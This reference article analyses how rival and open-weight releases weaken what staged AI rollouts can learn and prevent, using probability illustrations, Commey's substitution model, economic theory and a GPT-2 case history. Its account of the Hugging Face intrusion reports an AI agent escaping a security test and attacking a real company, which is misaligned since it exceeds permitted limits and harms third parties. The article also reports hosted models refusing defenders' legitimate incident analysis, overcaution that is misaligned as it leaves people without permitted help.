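# How competitor and open-weight releases erode the learning value of staged rollout

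## What staged rollout is meant to teach and to prevent

Staged rollout means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in steps and using each step to decide on the next. A developer may begin with a smaller version of a model, a short list of users, or some functions switched off, and widen access if nothing alarming happens. The usual reason is fear of misuse. A model that writes fluent prose can also write phishing emails, and one that finds security flaws for a software maintainer can find them for an intruder. Developers hope the early steps will show how people misuse the system while few people have access to it. This depends on the developer being more or less the only source of the capability. If a competitor sells something similar or publishes a model anyone can download, the developer is no longer the only source, and since 2019 developers have had to ask how much value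 staged rollout still has.

### The forms it takes

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes during 2019, smallest first. In its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI reasoned that output tends to improve with size, so findings from small models could guide decisions about the large ones. At each stage, it let people download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. OpenAI could postpone the next size, but it could not take back the last one, and it had no log of what people did with their copies. To learn about their use, it talked to other researchers and read forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

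It also gave four research institutions early access as trusted testers, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University, for instance, studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation, and a center at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists might do with the model. Such testers can tell a developer what someone determined to misuse a model could achieve, but not how many people would try.

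In a preview, the developer admits more people, either by picking them or by drawing from a waitlist, and decides how many to let in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to roughly 50 partners, and according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) it added about 150 organizations in June. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned wider access to its own security tools, for thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, all subject to verification.

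Most previews now run on hosted access. The model stays on the developer's computers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can then log requests, cap their rate, close an account or change a filter for everybody at once. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020 because, as it later told a US government agency, access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications" (OpenAI, 2024). Hosting does not guarantee that the developer can review requests, though, because some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no data. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's more permissive security models might come with limits in such cases.

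Finally, a developer can restrict a model's functions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model. The public version, Fable 5.2, has safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted organizations. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

The two main differences between publishing open weights and any form of hosted release are that the developer cannot rescind access and, by default, does not observe use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists both among five distinctive properties of open models. Users can also retrain the model until its refusals disappear.

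| Form of release | What the developer can observe | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models first, as downloads | Public traces: forums, shared code, research | Nothing already out; it can only hold back the next size |
| Trusted testers | The testers' reports | Access, where the model is hosted |
| Hosted preview | Requests from the people it admitted | Accounts, or the whole preview |
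| Hosted access for the public | Requests from all users, apart from those with no-retention terms | Accounts, functions, the model itself |
| Restricted functions | Attempts to get around the restriction | Any function it has opened |
| Open weights | Public traces, and whatever hosting companies pass on | Nothing |

### How the term has widened

In 2019 OpenAI defined staged release as the "gradual release of a family of models over time," with each model larger than the last. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses the phrase more broadly, for any release of a system in steps, with time between them to research harms and watch for malicious actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes releasing models "to progressively larger groups," so that more people get access to the same model at each stage.

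OpenAI has extended the idea further in what it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats successive generations of models as the steps, and holds that the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one in general use. This approach includes almost everyone in the test group. The same document describes the handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution."

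Staging can also end in open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI broadened access and offered an API, and it released the weights last. (Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this account is partly its own.) The older and newer senses of staging have little in common beyond the order of events. OpenAI published GPT-2 in successive sizes and learned from public traces, a developer that runs an API learns from logs, and one that admits fifty security teams learns mostly about security flaws. Calling a release "staged" therefore doesn't specify what the developer could learn from it.

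### Two purposes

Staged rollout is meant to teach the developer what people try, how often they try it, and whether the filters work, and to limit how much misuse the public faces in the meantime. A developer can achieve either aim without the other. It can learn by attacking its own model in the laboratory, which exposes no one, or limit exposure by locking a finished model away and learning nothing from users. Staged rollout achieves some of both, but the aims conflict because a group chosen for its trustworthiness contains few of the people whose behavior the developer most needs to understand.

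Limiting exposure also gives other people time to prepare. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues hoped that researchers would use this time to work on countermeasures and that the public would grow warier of what it read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which lists staged release as a way "to prepare the external ecosystem." The most concrete version is a defender-first window, when only selected defenders have the model, and its value depends on how much they get done in that time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set one up so that partners could find and repair flaws in important software before the capability spread.

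Hosted access can help a developer both learn about misuse and prevent it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models. It argued that if the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without ever dealing with OpenAI. This is a good argument for hosting, but it doesn't establish what the hackers did after losing their accounts.

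### Three kinds of information

The information a stage produces is of three kinds, and they do not depend equally on what rivals do.

Some of what a staged rollout is meant to teach concerns **faults in the developer's own system**, such as a filter that misses rephrased requests or a model that refuses harmless work. Anthropic planned to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous model and refine them there before relying on them for Mythos-class systems. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers who intend to publish weights eventually can use a beta test to find out whether a model needs further treatment, such as training that suppresses a particular ability, while there is still time to apply it. These findings depend least on rivals, because a filter that lets an attack through will do so whatever else is on the market.

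Other findings concern how the developer's own users behave, including what they ask for, which abuses recur, and how they respond to a refusal. OpenAI says several years of API access taught it how people misuse models at the level of GPT-3. Such lessons are sound, but they describe only the developer's own users, and that group can change when the competition changes. People who know that a company keeps logs may also behave better on its servers than they would elsewhere.

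The most ambitious inference is about **misuse in society**, meaning how much harm the capability causes, and of what kind, once people have it. This is what a government would most like to know, and it is also the inference that depends most on what rivals do. OpenAI attempted it with GPT-2. Its monitoring found discussion of misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale abuse, which helped persuade it to publish the full model. Solaiman and colleagues added that state-backed groups are much harder to detect.

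Moving from "we have seen little misuse" to "this capability causes little misuse" takes two assumptions. The developer must be able to detect a fair part of the misuse of its own model, and it must control most access to the capability while the stage lasts. The second can be put in symbols. Let *D* be the misuse that runs through the developer's model during the stage, and *S* the misuse that runs through everyone else's. The public faces

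*E* = *D* + *S*.

If *S* is close to zero, *D* approximates *E*, and limiting *D* also limits *E*. Both purposes of staging depend on *S* being close to zero, but the developer can't confirm this from its logs because they don't record *S*.

In its 2019 report, OpenAI acknowledged that the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what others decide, and that it had largely failed to find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2. Later proposals for careful release did not remove the problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several of them, including structured access (providing a capability only through an interface that the developer controls), and observes that all are decisions a developer makes about its own interface.

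### Substitutes, exposure, lead time and marginal risk

A **substitute** is another model good enough for a particular use or misuse, even if it doesn't match the restricted model overall. Writing a passable phishing email takes far less capability than building a working attack on an operating system, so the same model may be a substitute for the first but not the second.

**Exposure** is the total misuse of a capability that the public faces, whichever model it comes from: the *E* above.

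**Lead time** is the period between a developer's first access to a capability and the arrival of a substitute outside its control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. This estimate is a rough guide at best, since it averages over many tasks and leaves out rivals' closed models. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

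**Marginal risk** is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it: name the threat and the people behind it, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defenses, look for evidence that the new model adds risk, ask how easily defenses could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also ran two trial analyses of their own. In the first, they found that open image models had added considerably to the problem of fake sexual pictures, because users could tune the models to depict a specific person and non-experts could then produce images with far less effort than in Photoshop. In the second, they judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, partly because attackers already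 had good tools. That judgment was about the models of early 2024, and Mythos Preview has since found thousands of serious flaws.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a guide to exposure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. If every developer compares its model with the most recent release, each can truthfully report a small increase while total risk rises.

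### Available is not the same as usable

Posting a model's weights does not necessarily give everyone a substitute right away. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability from access, which depends on resources, technical usability and whether the model suits the task. By their figures from early 2025, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialized processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, even at reduced numerical precision. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of processors.

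Few scammers will spend that much, but they may not have to. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer, and DeepSeek's own hosted service charged $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output when GPT-4 cost $30. Commercial hosts also rent out open models, which is often the easiest way to use a large one. Kapoor and colleagues note that a dedicated host knows which models it is running and may agree to watch for abuse, so hosting restores a little of the visibility into how a model is used that was lost when it was published.

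Skill is a barrier too, although one person can lower it for many. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among the well-resourced, because serving and retraining them takes so much computing power and expertise. But they also describe professional teams stripping out the safeguards and posting altered versions that ordinary users download and run unchanged. The lead time over a state agency may therefore end on the day of publication, and the lead time over an amateur some weeks or months later, when someone makes the model cheap and easy enough to use.

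## How a rival release changes the evidence and the exposure

A substitute that arrives during a staged rollout changes both what the developer can learn and how much harm restricting access prevents, and these can change by very different amounts. A preview for loyal partners may keep producing useful logs long after everyone outside it has a substitute, when restricting access may prevent little harm. Misusers may leave a preview open to strangers within a week, leaving the developer less to learn about misuse, even though most of the people it excludes still have nothing as good.

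### Misusers leave the monitored system

Someone who can run a rival's model on their own hardware can misuse it without appearing in the developer's logs. The developer can't tell from those logs how many misusers have switched, because someone who has switched looks the same as someone who has given up, and someone who never applied for access leaves no record.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new capability has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The preview would lead to an average of 10 serious incidents if the capability is dangerous and 2 if it isn't. Suppose also that incidents occur independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing none is then exp(−*m*), where *m* is the average.

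The developer sees none. To update its odds, it divides the chance of that result if the capability is dangerous by the chance if it isn't, which gives the likelihood ratio. Let *d* be the share of misusers who have gone to a substitute. The two averages fall to 10(1−*d*) and 2(1−*d*), and the likelihood ratio is

exp(−10(1−*d*)) / exp(−2(1−*d*)) = exp(−8(1−*d*)).

If the developer starts at even odds that the capability is dangerous, the updated probability is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. If the developer sees *k* incidents instead of none, the ratio is 5^*k* times as large.

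| Share displaced (*d*) | Average incidents if dangerous | Average if not | Probability of "dangerous" after no incidents | After two incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1.8% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 31% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 48% | 96% |

An empty log almost rules out danger if nobody has left, but if nine-tenths have left, it only lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 31%. In that case, a developer that assumes nobody has left will report a probability about 900 times too low.

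A few incidents can mislead the developer even more. A harmless capability would normally produce two incidents on average, so a developer unaware of displacement finds two reassuring. But if nine-tenths of misusers have moved to the rival release, two incidents are ten times what a harmless capability would produce, and the capability is very probably dangerous.

The developer doesn't know *d*, and even a small doubt about it has a large effect on its estimates. Say the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that no misusers have left and a 10% chance that nine-tenths have. After no incidents, it should put the probability of danger at 15%. It should also raise its estimate of the chance that misusers have left from 10% to 49%, because displacement would produce an empty log.

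These estimates are still generous to the developer because they assume that it detects every incident on its own system, and that misusers leave at the same rate whether or not the capability is dangerous. Misusers may be more likely to leave if it is dangerous, since people with serious plans have the most reason to avoid being watched. In the extreme case where nine-tenths leave if the capability is dangerous and nobody leaves if it isn't, an empty log raises the probability of danger to 73%.

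### Incidents lose their source

The developer could try to make up for thin logs by counting incidents in the wider world. This works fairly well while its model is the only one with a given capability, because any incident that required the capability must have involved that model. Once a substitute exists, someone has to establish which model the culprit used.

An intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how hard it can be to trace an attack to a model. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a break-in that an autonomous AI agent carried out from end to end. Staff analyzed more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), but could not name the model. They did not know whether it was hosted or open-weight, eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI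 Agent Attack* reported. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own and had escaped from a security test, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The intrusion was a laboratory testing accident rather than a case of misuse. Still, a technically expert victim could not attribute the attack until the model's developer came forward, which nobody is in a position to do when a criminal runs a copy of a model on their own machine.

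Public incident records don't fill the gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that existing databases rely on press reports and voluntary submissions and lack activity logs and details of the system involved. A user who complains to OpenAI can attach a conversation number that lets the company find the relevant log, but outsiders can't look it up. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a report form that asks for the name and version of each model that may have contributed. That would help when a company reports a failure of its own product, but the form covers systems "known to the reporter," and the victim of a fraud or a break-in usually doesn't know which model was involved.

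If the developer can't tell which model was involved in an incident, it may blame its own preview for harm that came through the rival's model, or dismiss harm that came through its own.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Once a rival model is available, even an incident that the developer can trace to its own model no longer shows that releasing that model caused the harm. A fraudster caught using the preview might otherwise have used the rival's model. If nine in ten such people would have done so with equal success, then on average only one in ten incidents in the preview is harm that the preview added.

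Those ten incidents are still evidence that the capability is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence about whether this developer should withhold it. A developer can easily confuse the two. It might tighten access, which prevents only one of the ten, or it might assume that all ten would have happened anyway and stop looking. Some developers have since built marginal risk into their rules, but to estimate it they need to know how many misusers would have succeeded elsewhere, and they have little way of finding out. A developer can close an account and see that the requests stop, but it doesn't see where the person goes.

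### Less time to watch

A rival release also gives the developer a commercial reason to end the preview early. In the illustration, cutting the preview short has the same effect as losing misusers. If the preview runs for a fraction *f* of its planned length, the likelihood ratio after no incidents is

exp(−8*f*(1−*d*)).

If the developer stops the preview a quarter of the way through and no misusers have left, the remaining probability of danger is 12%, compared with 0.03% after the full preview. Lowering the probability to 5% takes 37% of the planned period if no misusers leave, and about 3.7 times the planned period if nine-tenths of them leave. A rival's release therefore increases the preview time the developer needs while reducing the time available.

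Admitting more people faster only partly makes up for this. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from wider use, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Some side effects, such as fraud that victims discover months later, appear only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. In the paper's model, scaling up is also irreversible, so it carries a risk that waiting doesn't.

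Economists have long studied the pressure to stop waiting. A firm that can invest now or later has an option to wait, which is valuable when the future is uncertain and the investment can't be undone. A firm with no rivals will often hold off until the expected profit is large. Steven Grenadier (2002) modeled several firms facing the same choice and found that competition drastically reduces the value of waiting, so firms invest when the expected profit is close to zero. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that his equilibria hold only if each firm fixes its plan in advance and does not react to the others. If firms can react, any of them can gain by investing slightly sooner and taking its rivals' opportunity. Back and Paulsen describe one equilibrium with reacting firms in which the option to wait is worth nothing and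 every firm invests as soon as the expected return covers the cost.

A staged rollout is a kind of waiting, so these models are a useful parallel up to a point. They concern the firm's own profit, so they explain why a developer might abandon a preview when a rival appears, but they do not imply that the evidence has become worthless to everyone else. The public may want to know whether a capability is dangerous just as much as before, even if waiting to find out is no longer profitable for the developer.

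### What restraint still prevents

Even a preview that teaches nothing may still protect people. Let *H* be the harm that the restricted model would have enabled over some period if the developer had released it freely, and let *s* be the share of that harm that happens anyway because people find a substitute. Restraint then prevents

*H*(1−*s*).

The cautious developer's restriction prevents all of *H* when there is no substitute, but only a tenth of it when *s* is 0.9. As *s* approaches one, the developer's decision makes almost no difference, because the public's exposure depends on the least restricted model that is good enough for the misuse in question.

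The shares *d* and *s* are not interchangeable, because they describe different people. The share *d* concerns misusers who would otherwise have turned up in the preview, where the developer could have watched them, whereas *s* concerns everyone a free release would have served, most of whom would never have gotten into the preview. A preview limited to fifty banks may have hardly any misusers to lose, so the developer learns little from *d*, even as *s* may be climbing toward one among people who have never dealt with the company.

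One should also measure *s* by harm rather than headcount. Suppose a hundred people want to misuse a model, and the ten most skilled would do 80% of the damage. If only those ten manage to run the rival's model, *s* is 0.8, even though only a tenth of the people have moved. This is likely soon after the release of a large open model, which takes money and expertise to run. For misuse such as petty fraud, where most of the harm comes from large numbers of unskilled people, *s* may stay low until someone produces a version that is cheap and easy to run. A substitute that works poorly also adds less to *s*, since people who switch to it do less damage than they would have with the restricted model.

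### Commey's model of who is delayed

Restricting a release gains time, and Commey models who benefits from it. One group is well-resourced adversaries, such as state agencies or organized criminals, and the other is a scattered population of defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software. Each group waits for an adequate substitute. The wait is exponentially distributed, so the chance of getting a substitute in the next month is the same however long the group has already waited. Adversaries get substitutes at a rate of λ per year and defenders at a rate of ν, so their average waits are 1/λ and 1/ν years. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 and ν is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

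An adversary may have several routes to a substitute, such as theft, building its own model, or a competitor's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add up to the total rate, λ. A rival's open release adds a route with a high rate, so it can raise λ sharply overnight.

Commey calls the first result **access inversion**. Discount the future at a rate ρ, so that access now counts for more than access later. The expected discounted time for which adversaries hold the capability under restriction is

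λ / (ρ(λ+ρ)),

and the formula for defenders is the same with ν in place of λ. The expression grows with the rate, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ is greater than ν. At Commey's baseline, with ρ at 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. A developer that withholds its model to protect defenders may in this way be holding back the defenders more.

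In one small example, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyze the intrusion with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey notes that nobody measured how often such refusals occur or how much GLM 5.2 mattered to the outcome.

The model also gives the chance that a defender-first window works. Selected defenders get the model at the start, but they are protected only once they have deployed something with it, which they do at a rate μ. The developer plans to release the model publicly after a time τ. The window succeeds if the defenders deploy before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release, and the probability of that is

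μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ)).

Commey considers a case with slow defenders and fast adversaries, where μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and τ = 1 year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or one-ninth, and the second is 1 − exp(−4.5), or about 0.99, so the window has about a 0.11 probability of success. A longer window would hardly help, because even one that never ended would succeed only one time in nine.

The rival causes only part of this failure. Under the same formula, these slow defenders would succeed only 39% of the time even with no adversary substitution (λ = 0), because they need two years on average and have one. Substitution lowers that to 11%. If the defenders worked five times as fast (μ = 2.5), they would succeed 38% of the time despite the substitutes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from a different model of release timing. It finds that the speed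 of generating and testing patches matters most to whether attacks succeed, and that the defenders' longer chain of work is the binding constraint. A developer that wants more from a window would do better to help its partners deploy than to extend the window.

Commey applies the formula only to defenders. Extending it to learning is this reference's own interpretation. Let μ be the rate at which the developer gathers enough evidence to decide on the next stage. The formula then gives the chance that the developer has that evidence before both the substitute's arrival and the scheduled release. If the developer needs six months on average (μ = 2), plans a one-year preview, and expects a substitute in a year on average (λ = 1), the chance is 63%. If it expects a substitute in three months on average (λ = 4), the chance is 33%.

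This version is rough because it uses an exponential wait, which is memoryless, even though evidence accumulates over time. The formula also assumes that all learning ends when a substitute arrives, whereas in the earlier illustration the substitute only scales down the evidence by a factor of 1−*d*. But it does show that a developer who learns slowly can lose most of the value of a preview without making any mistake.

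λ is also hard to estimate. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey warns against treating that gap as the average wait, which would put λ a little above 2, because the gap between two release dates is not the time a particular group needs to get a model working. Commey also acknowledges a more awkward limitation: the exponential model assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, with no common shocks. A rival's open release is a common shock because it reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. The advantage then goes to whichever group can put the model to use sooner.

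**Commey finds that fast substitution alone does not justify release.** It favors release only if wider participation also produces real defensive work and defenders turn access into protection about as fast as adversaries turn it into attacks. Commey's model also includes a third group, opportunistic misusers, who have almost no way to get a substitute under restriction. For them *s* is close to zero, so open release gives them nearly the whole capability. Release can also help adversaries more than defenders even when adversaries substitute faster. In one of Commey's cases, adversaries get substitutes at four times the defenders' rate but find the released model five times as useful, and after a year release has still added slightly more to adversaries' capability than to defenders'.

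Commey compared four policies at 2,048 combinations of assumptions: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Controlled access came out best at 25% of the combinations when adversaries were slow to switch to substitutes and at 13% when they were fast. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, raising the share from under 3% at the lowest levels to 38% at the highest. Commey chose the parameters to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Widening or narrowing the parameter ranges moved the overall share for controlled access between 8% and 32%. The paper is useful because it separates the quantities that a developer would have to measure, most of which nobody has measured.

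### The rival's release as an experiment

A rival's release deprives the cautious developer of information, but it is also an experiment on a far larger scale than any preview. The cautious developer can watch it without having exposed anyone itself.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) uses a simple model in which a harmful technology reveals its harm with a probability equal to the share of possible users who adopt it. Suppose the technology starts with a 50% probability of being harmful. If adoption reaches 10% and nothing bad happens, that probability falls only to 47%. If adoption reaches 90% without harm, it falls to 9%. In this model, a rival's mass release therefore provides much more evidence about harm than a small preview does.

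*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that society should adopt such technologies gradually while it learns about the risks. Gans attributes their disagreement with him to their assumption that learning comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which he calls "lab learning." Both are partly right about misuse, since developers can test a model's capabilities in a lab but need real users to learn what people will do with it. Gans also finds the case for rapid adoption stronger when society can reverse it, which isn't possible once weights are published.

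If a rival's experiment is informative, a developer may be tempted to leave the experimenting to the rival. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models several players who each divide their effort between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality, and who all see each other's results. One example is a set of health authorities deciding how many patients to put on a new drug, each able to learn from the others' trials. A player's belief depends on the total amount of experimentation, no matter who does it, so each would prefer that the others do it. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, the group experiments no more than a single player would, however many players there are.

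In that model the news is good, such as a drug that works. Misuse is bad news, a case that *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) treats separately. In its example, Airbus went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787. As long as nothing fails, every player grows more confident, and the presence of others leads players to try the risky option in circumstances where a lone player would not. Free-riding still keeps total experimentation below what would be best for the group. Applied to AI, this means that a month with no reported misuse after a rival's release should make a cautious developer bolder, provided none went undetected.

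That proviso weakens the comparison with batteries. A fire on an aircraft is hard to miss, and investigators know which battery was on board. In both theoretical models, the players see one another's actions and results, and all face the same unknown risk. A rival's AI model may have different strengths and weaker safeguards, and its users may not disclose their failures or crimes. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) extends the theory to players who must pay to see others' results or to share their own. That is closer to the position of a developer who has to fund researchers, buy threat reports, or persuade a competitor to talk.

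In the earlier illustration, suppose the rival's open release attracts ten times as many misusers as an undisturbed preview would have, and the cautious developer learns of one serious incident in ten. It should then hear of 10 incidents on average if the capability is dangerous and 2 if it isn't, the same as with the preview. The developer can therefore make up for poor visibility if the rival's release is large enough, but it has to know what share of incidents it is seeing. If it assumes one in ten when the true share is one in a hundred, it makes the same mistake as the developer who doesn't know *d*, and is falsely reassured by a lack of reported incidents from the rival's release as well as from its own.

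Outsiders can learn about an open model's capabilities much more reliably than about its misuse, because they can test the model themselves. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Lee (2026) started with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Any developer with a similar model can use that result, but it doesn't show how many people have tried the same thing with malicious intent.

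## GPT-2 and its replications, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and published the full version 264 days later, on November 5. For the last 75 of those days, anyone could download a model of the same size that two recent graduates had trained to match it. OpenAI had no usage logs that a rival could shrink by drawing users away, but their model cut short OpenAI's planned delay and complicated what the company could conclude from nine months of observation.

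### Four sizes in 264 days

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a few opening lines coherently for a page or more, though a good result often took several tries. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published the smallest version with a technical paper and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It expected other researchers to reproduce the work eventually, but said it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

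OpenAI considered its rivals from the start when deciding how to release GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI employee on the months before the announcement. People who heard about the model in 2018 told the employee not to release it before that November's US midterm elections. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related design and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI staff took this as a sign that others would soon publish similar systems in the usual way, and they wanted to set a different example first. The employee described withholding the model as partly symbolic, a way to start changing publication habits before the stakes became high.

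| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the published model | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models, for partners only |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | Six-month report and a model legal agreement for sharing |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2 text |

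(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.)

In May, OpenAI cited replication as one reason for releasing the next size, the 355-million-parameter model. It judged that many groups could already train an equally good one, and that this size carried much less risk than the full model.

### What OpenAI looked for and found

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's four research partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person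 had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

The Middlebury Institute's center on extremism retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed it could produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Texas studied how well detectors work on retrained versions, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

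OpenAI relied on monitoring public discussion to learn how many people were misusing the model. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers by skill, from amateurs through competent spammers to state-backed groups. By mid-May, discussion of misuse had declined, and the people discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had attracted them. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had still seen no actual instances.

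OpenAI could not check for misuse by searching the web for GPT-2's text, because detectors were not accurate enough. In August, it estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while the available methods reached the low to mid-90s. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a detector is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and 10,000 of a million articles are machine-written. It will catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 articles written by people, so about five in six flagged articles will be false positives. OpenAI's evidence about misuse therefore came mostly from people discussing it in places OpenAI could read.

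### The models that others built

In May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover, a GPT-2-style model for generating and detecting fake news. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. At first they released only the smaller versions, but they published their code, which others later adapted to replicate GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work. Google covered the expensive part by giving him a free week on a large cluster of its AI processors. He promised to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. By then he had published a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released.

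OpenAI staff talked to Leahy and helped him test his full-size copy, which turned out to perform poorly. Perplexity, the usual measure, is lower when a model predicts text better. On three standard datasets, his *Addendum* reports perplexities of 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for GPT-2 and 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 for his copy. He doubted that its text generation was even as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2, although someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model. On June 13, Leahy announced that he would not release it. Talking to OpenAI had not settled the matter, but a safety researcher outside the company then persuaded him that the field should get used to respecting safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model.

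Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, did publish their replication, OpenGPT-2, on August 22, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience in language modeling. OpenAI had withheld its training code, so they adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. Google again donated the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model's perplexities were close to GPT-2's on most datasets.

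Gokaslan and Cohen told WIRED that they had tried to tell OpenAI about their copy by writing to the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, but got no answer. A spokesperson replied that this researcher "gets a lot of email" and that the policy team had been watching a separate address set up for the purpose. The two sides first made contact on the day of the release. In its August report, OpenAI had judged the 774-million-parameter model roughly as good as the full one at producing fake news, and Gokaslan and Cohen inferred from this that their copy would add little danger.

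Two companies trained models larger than GPT-2. NVIDIA used its Megatron software to train an 8.3-billion-parameter model, which OpenAI's August post lists as trained rather than released. In September, Salesforce published the weights of CTRL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. OpenAI's August and November posts mention no conversation with either company.

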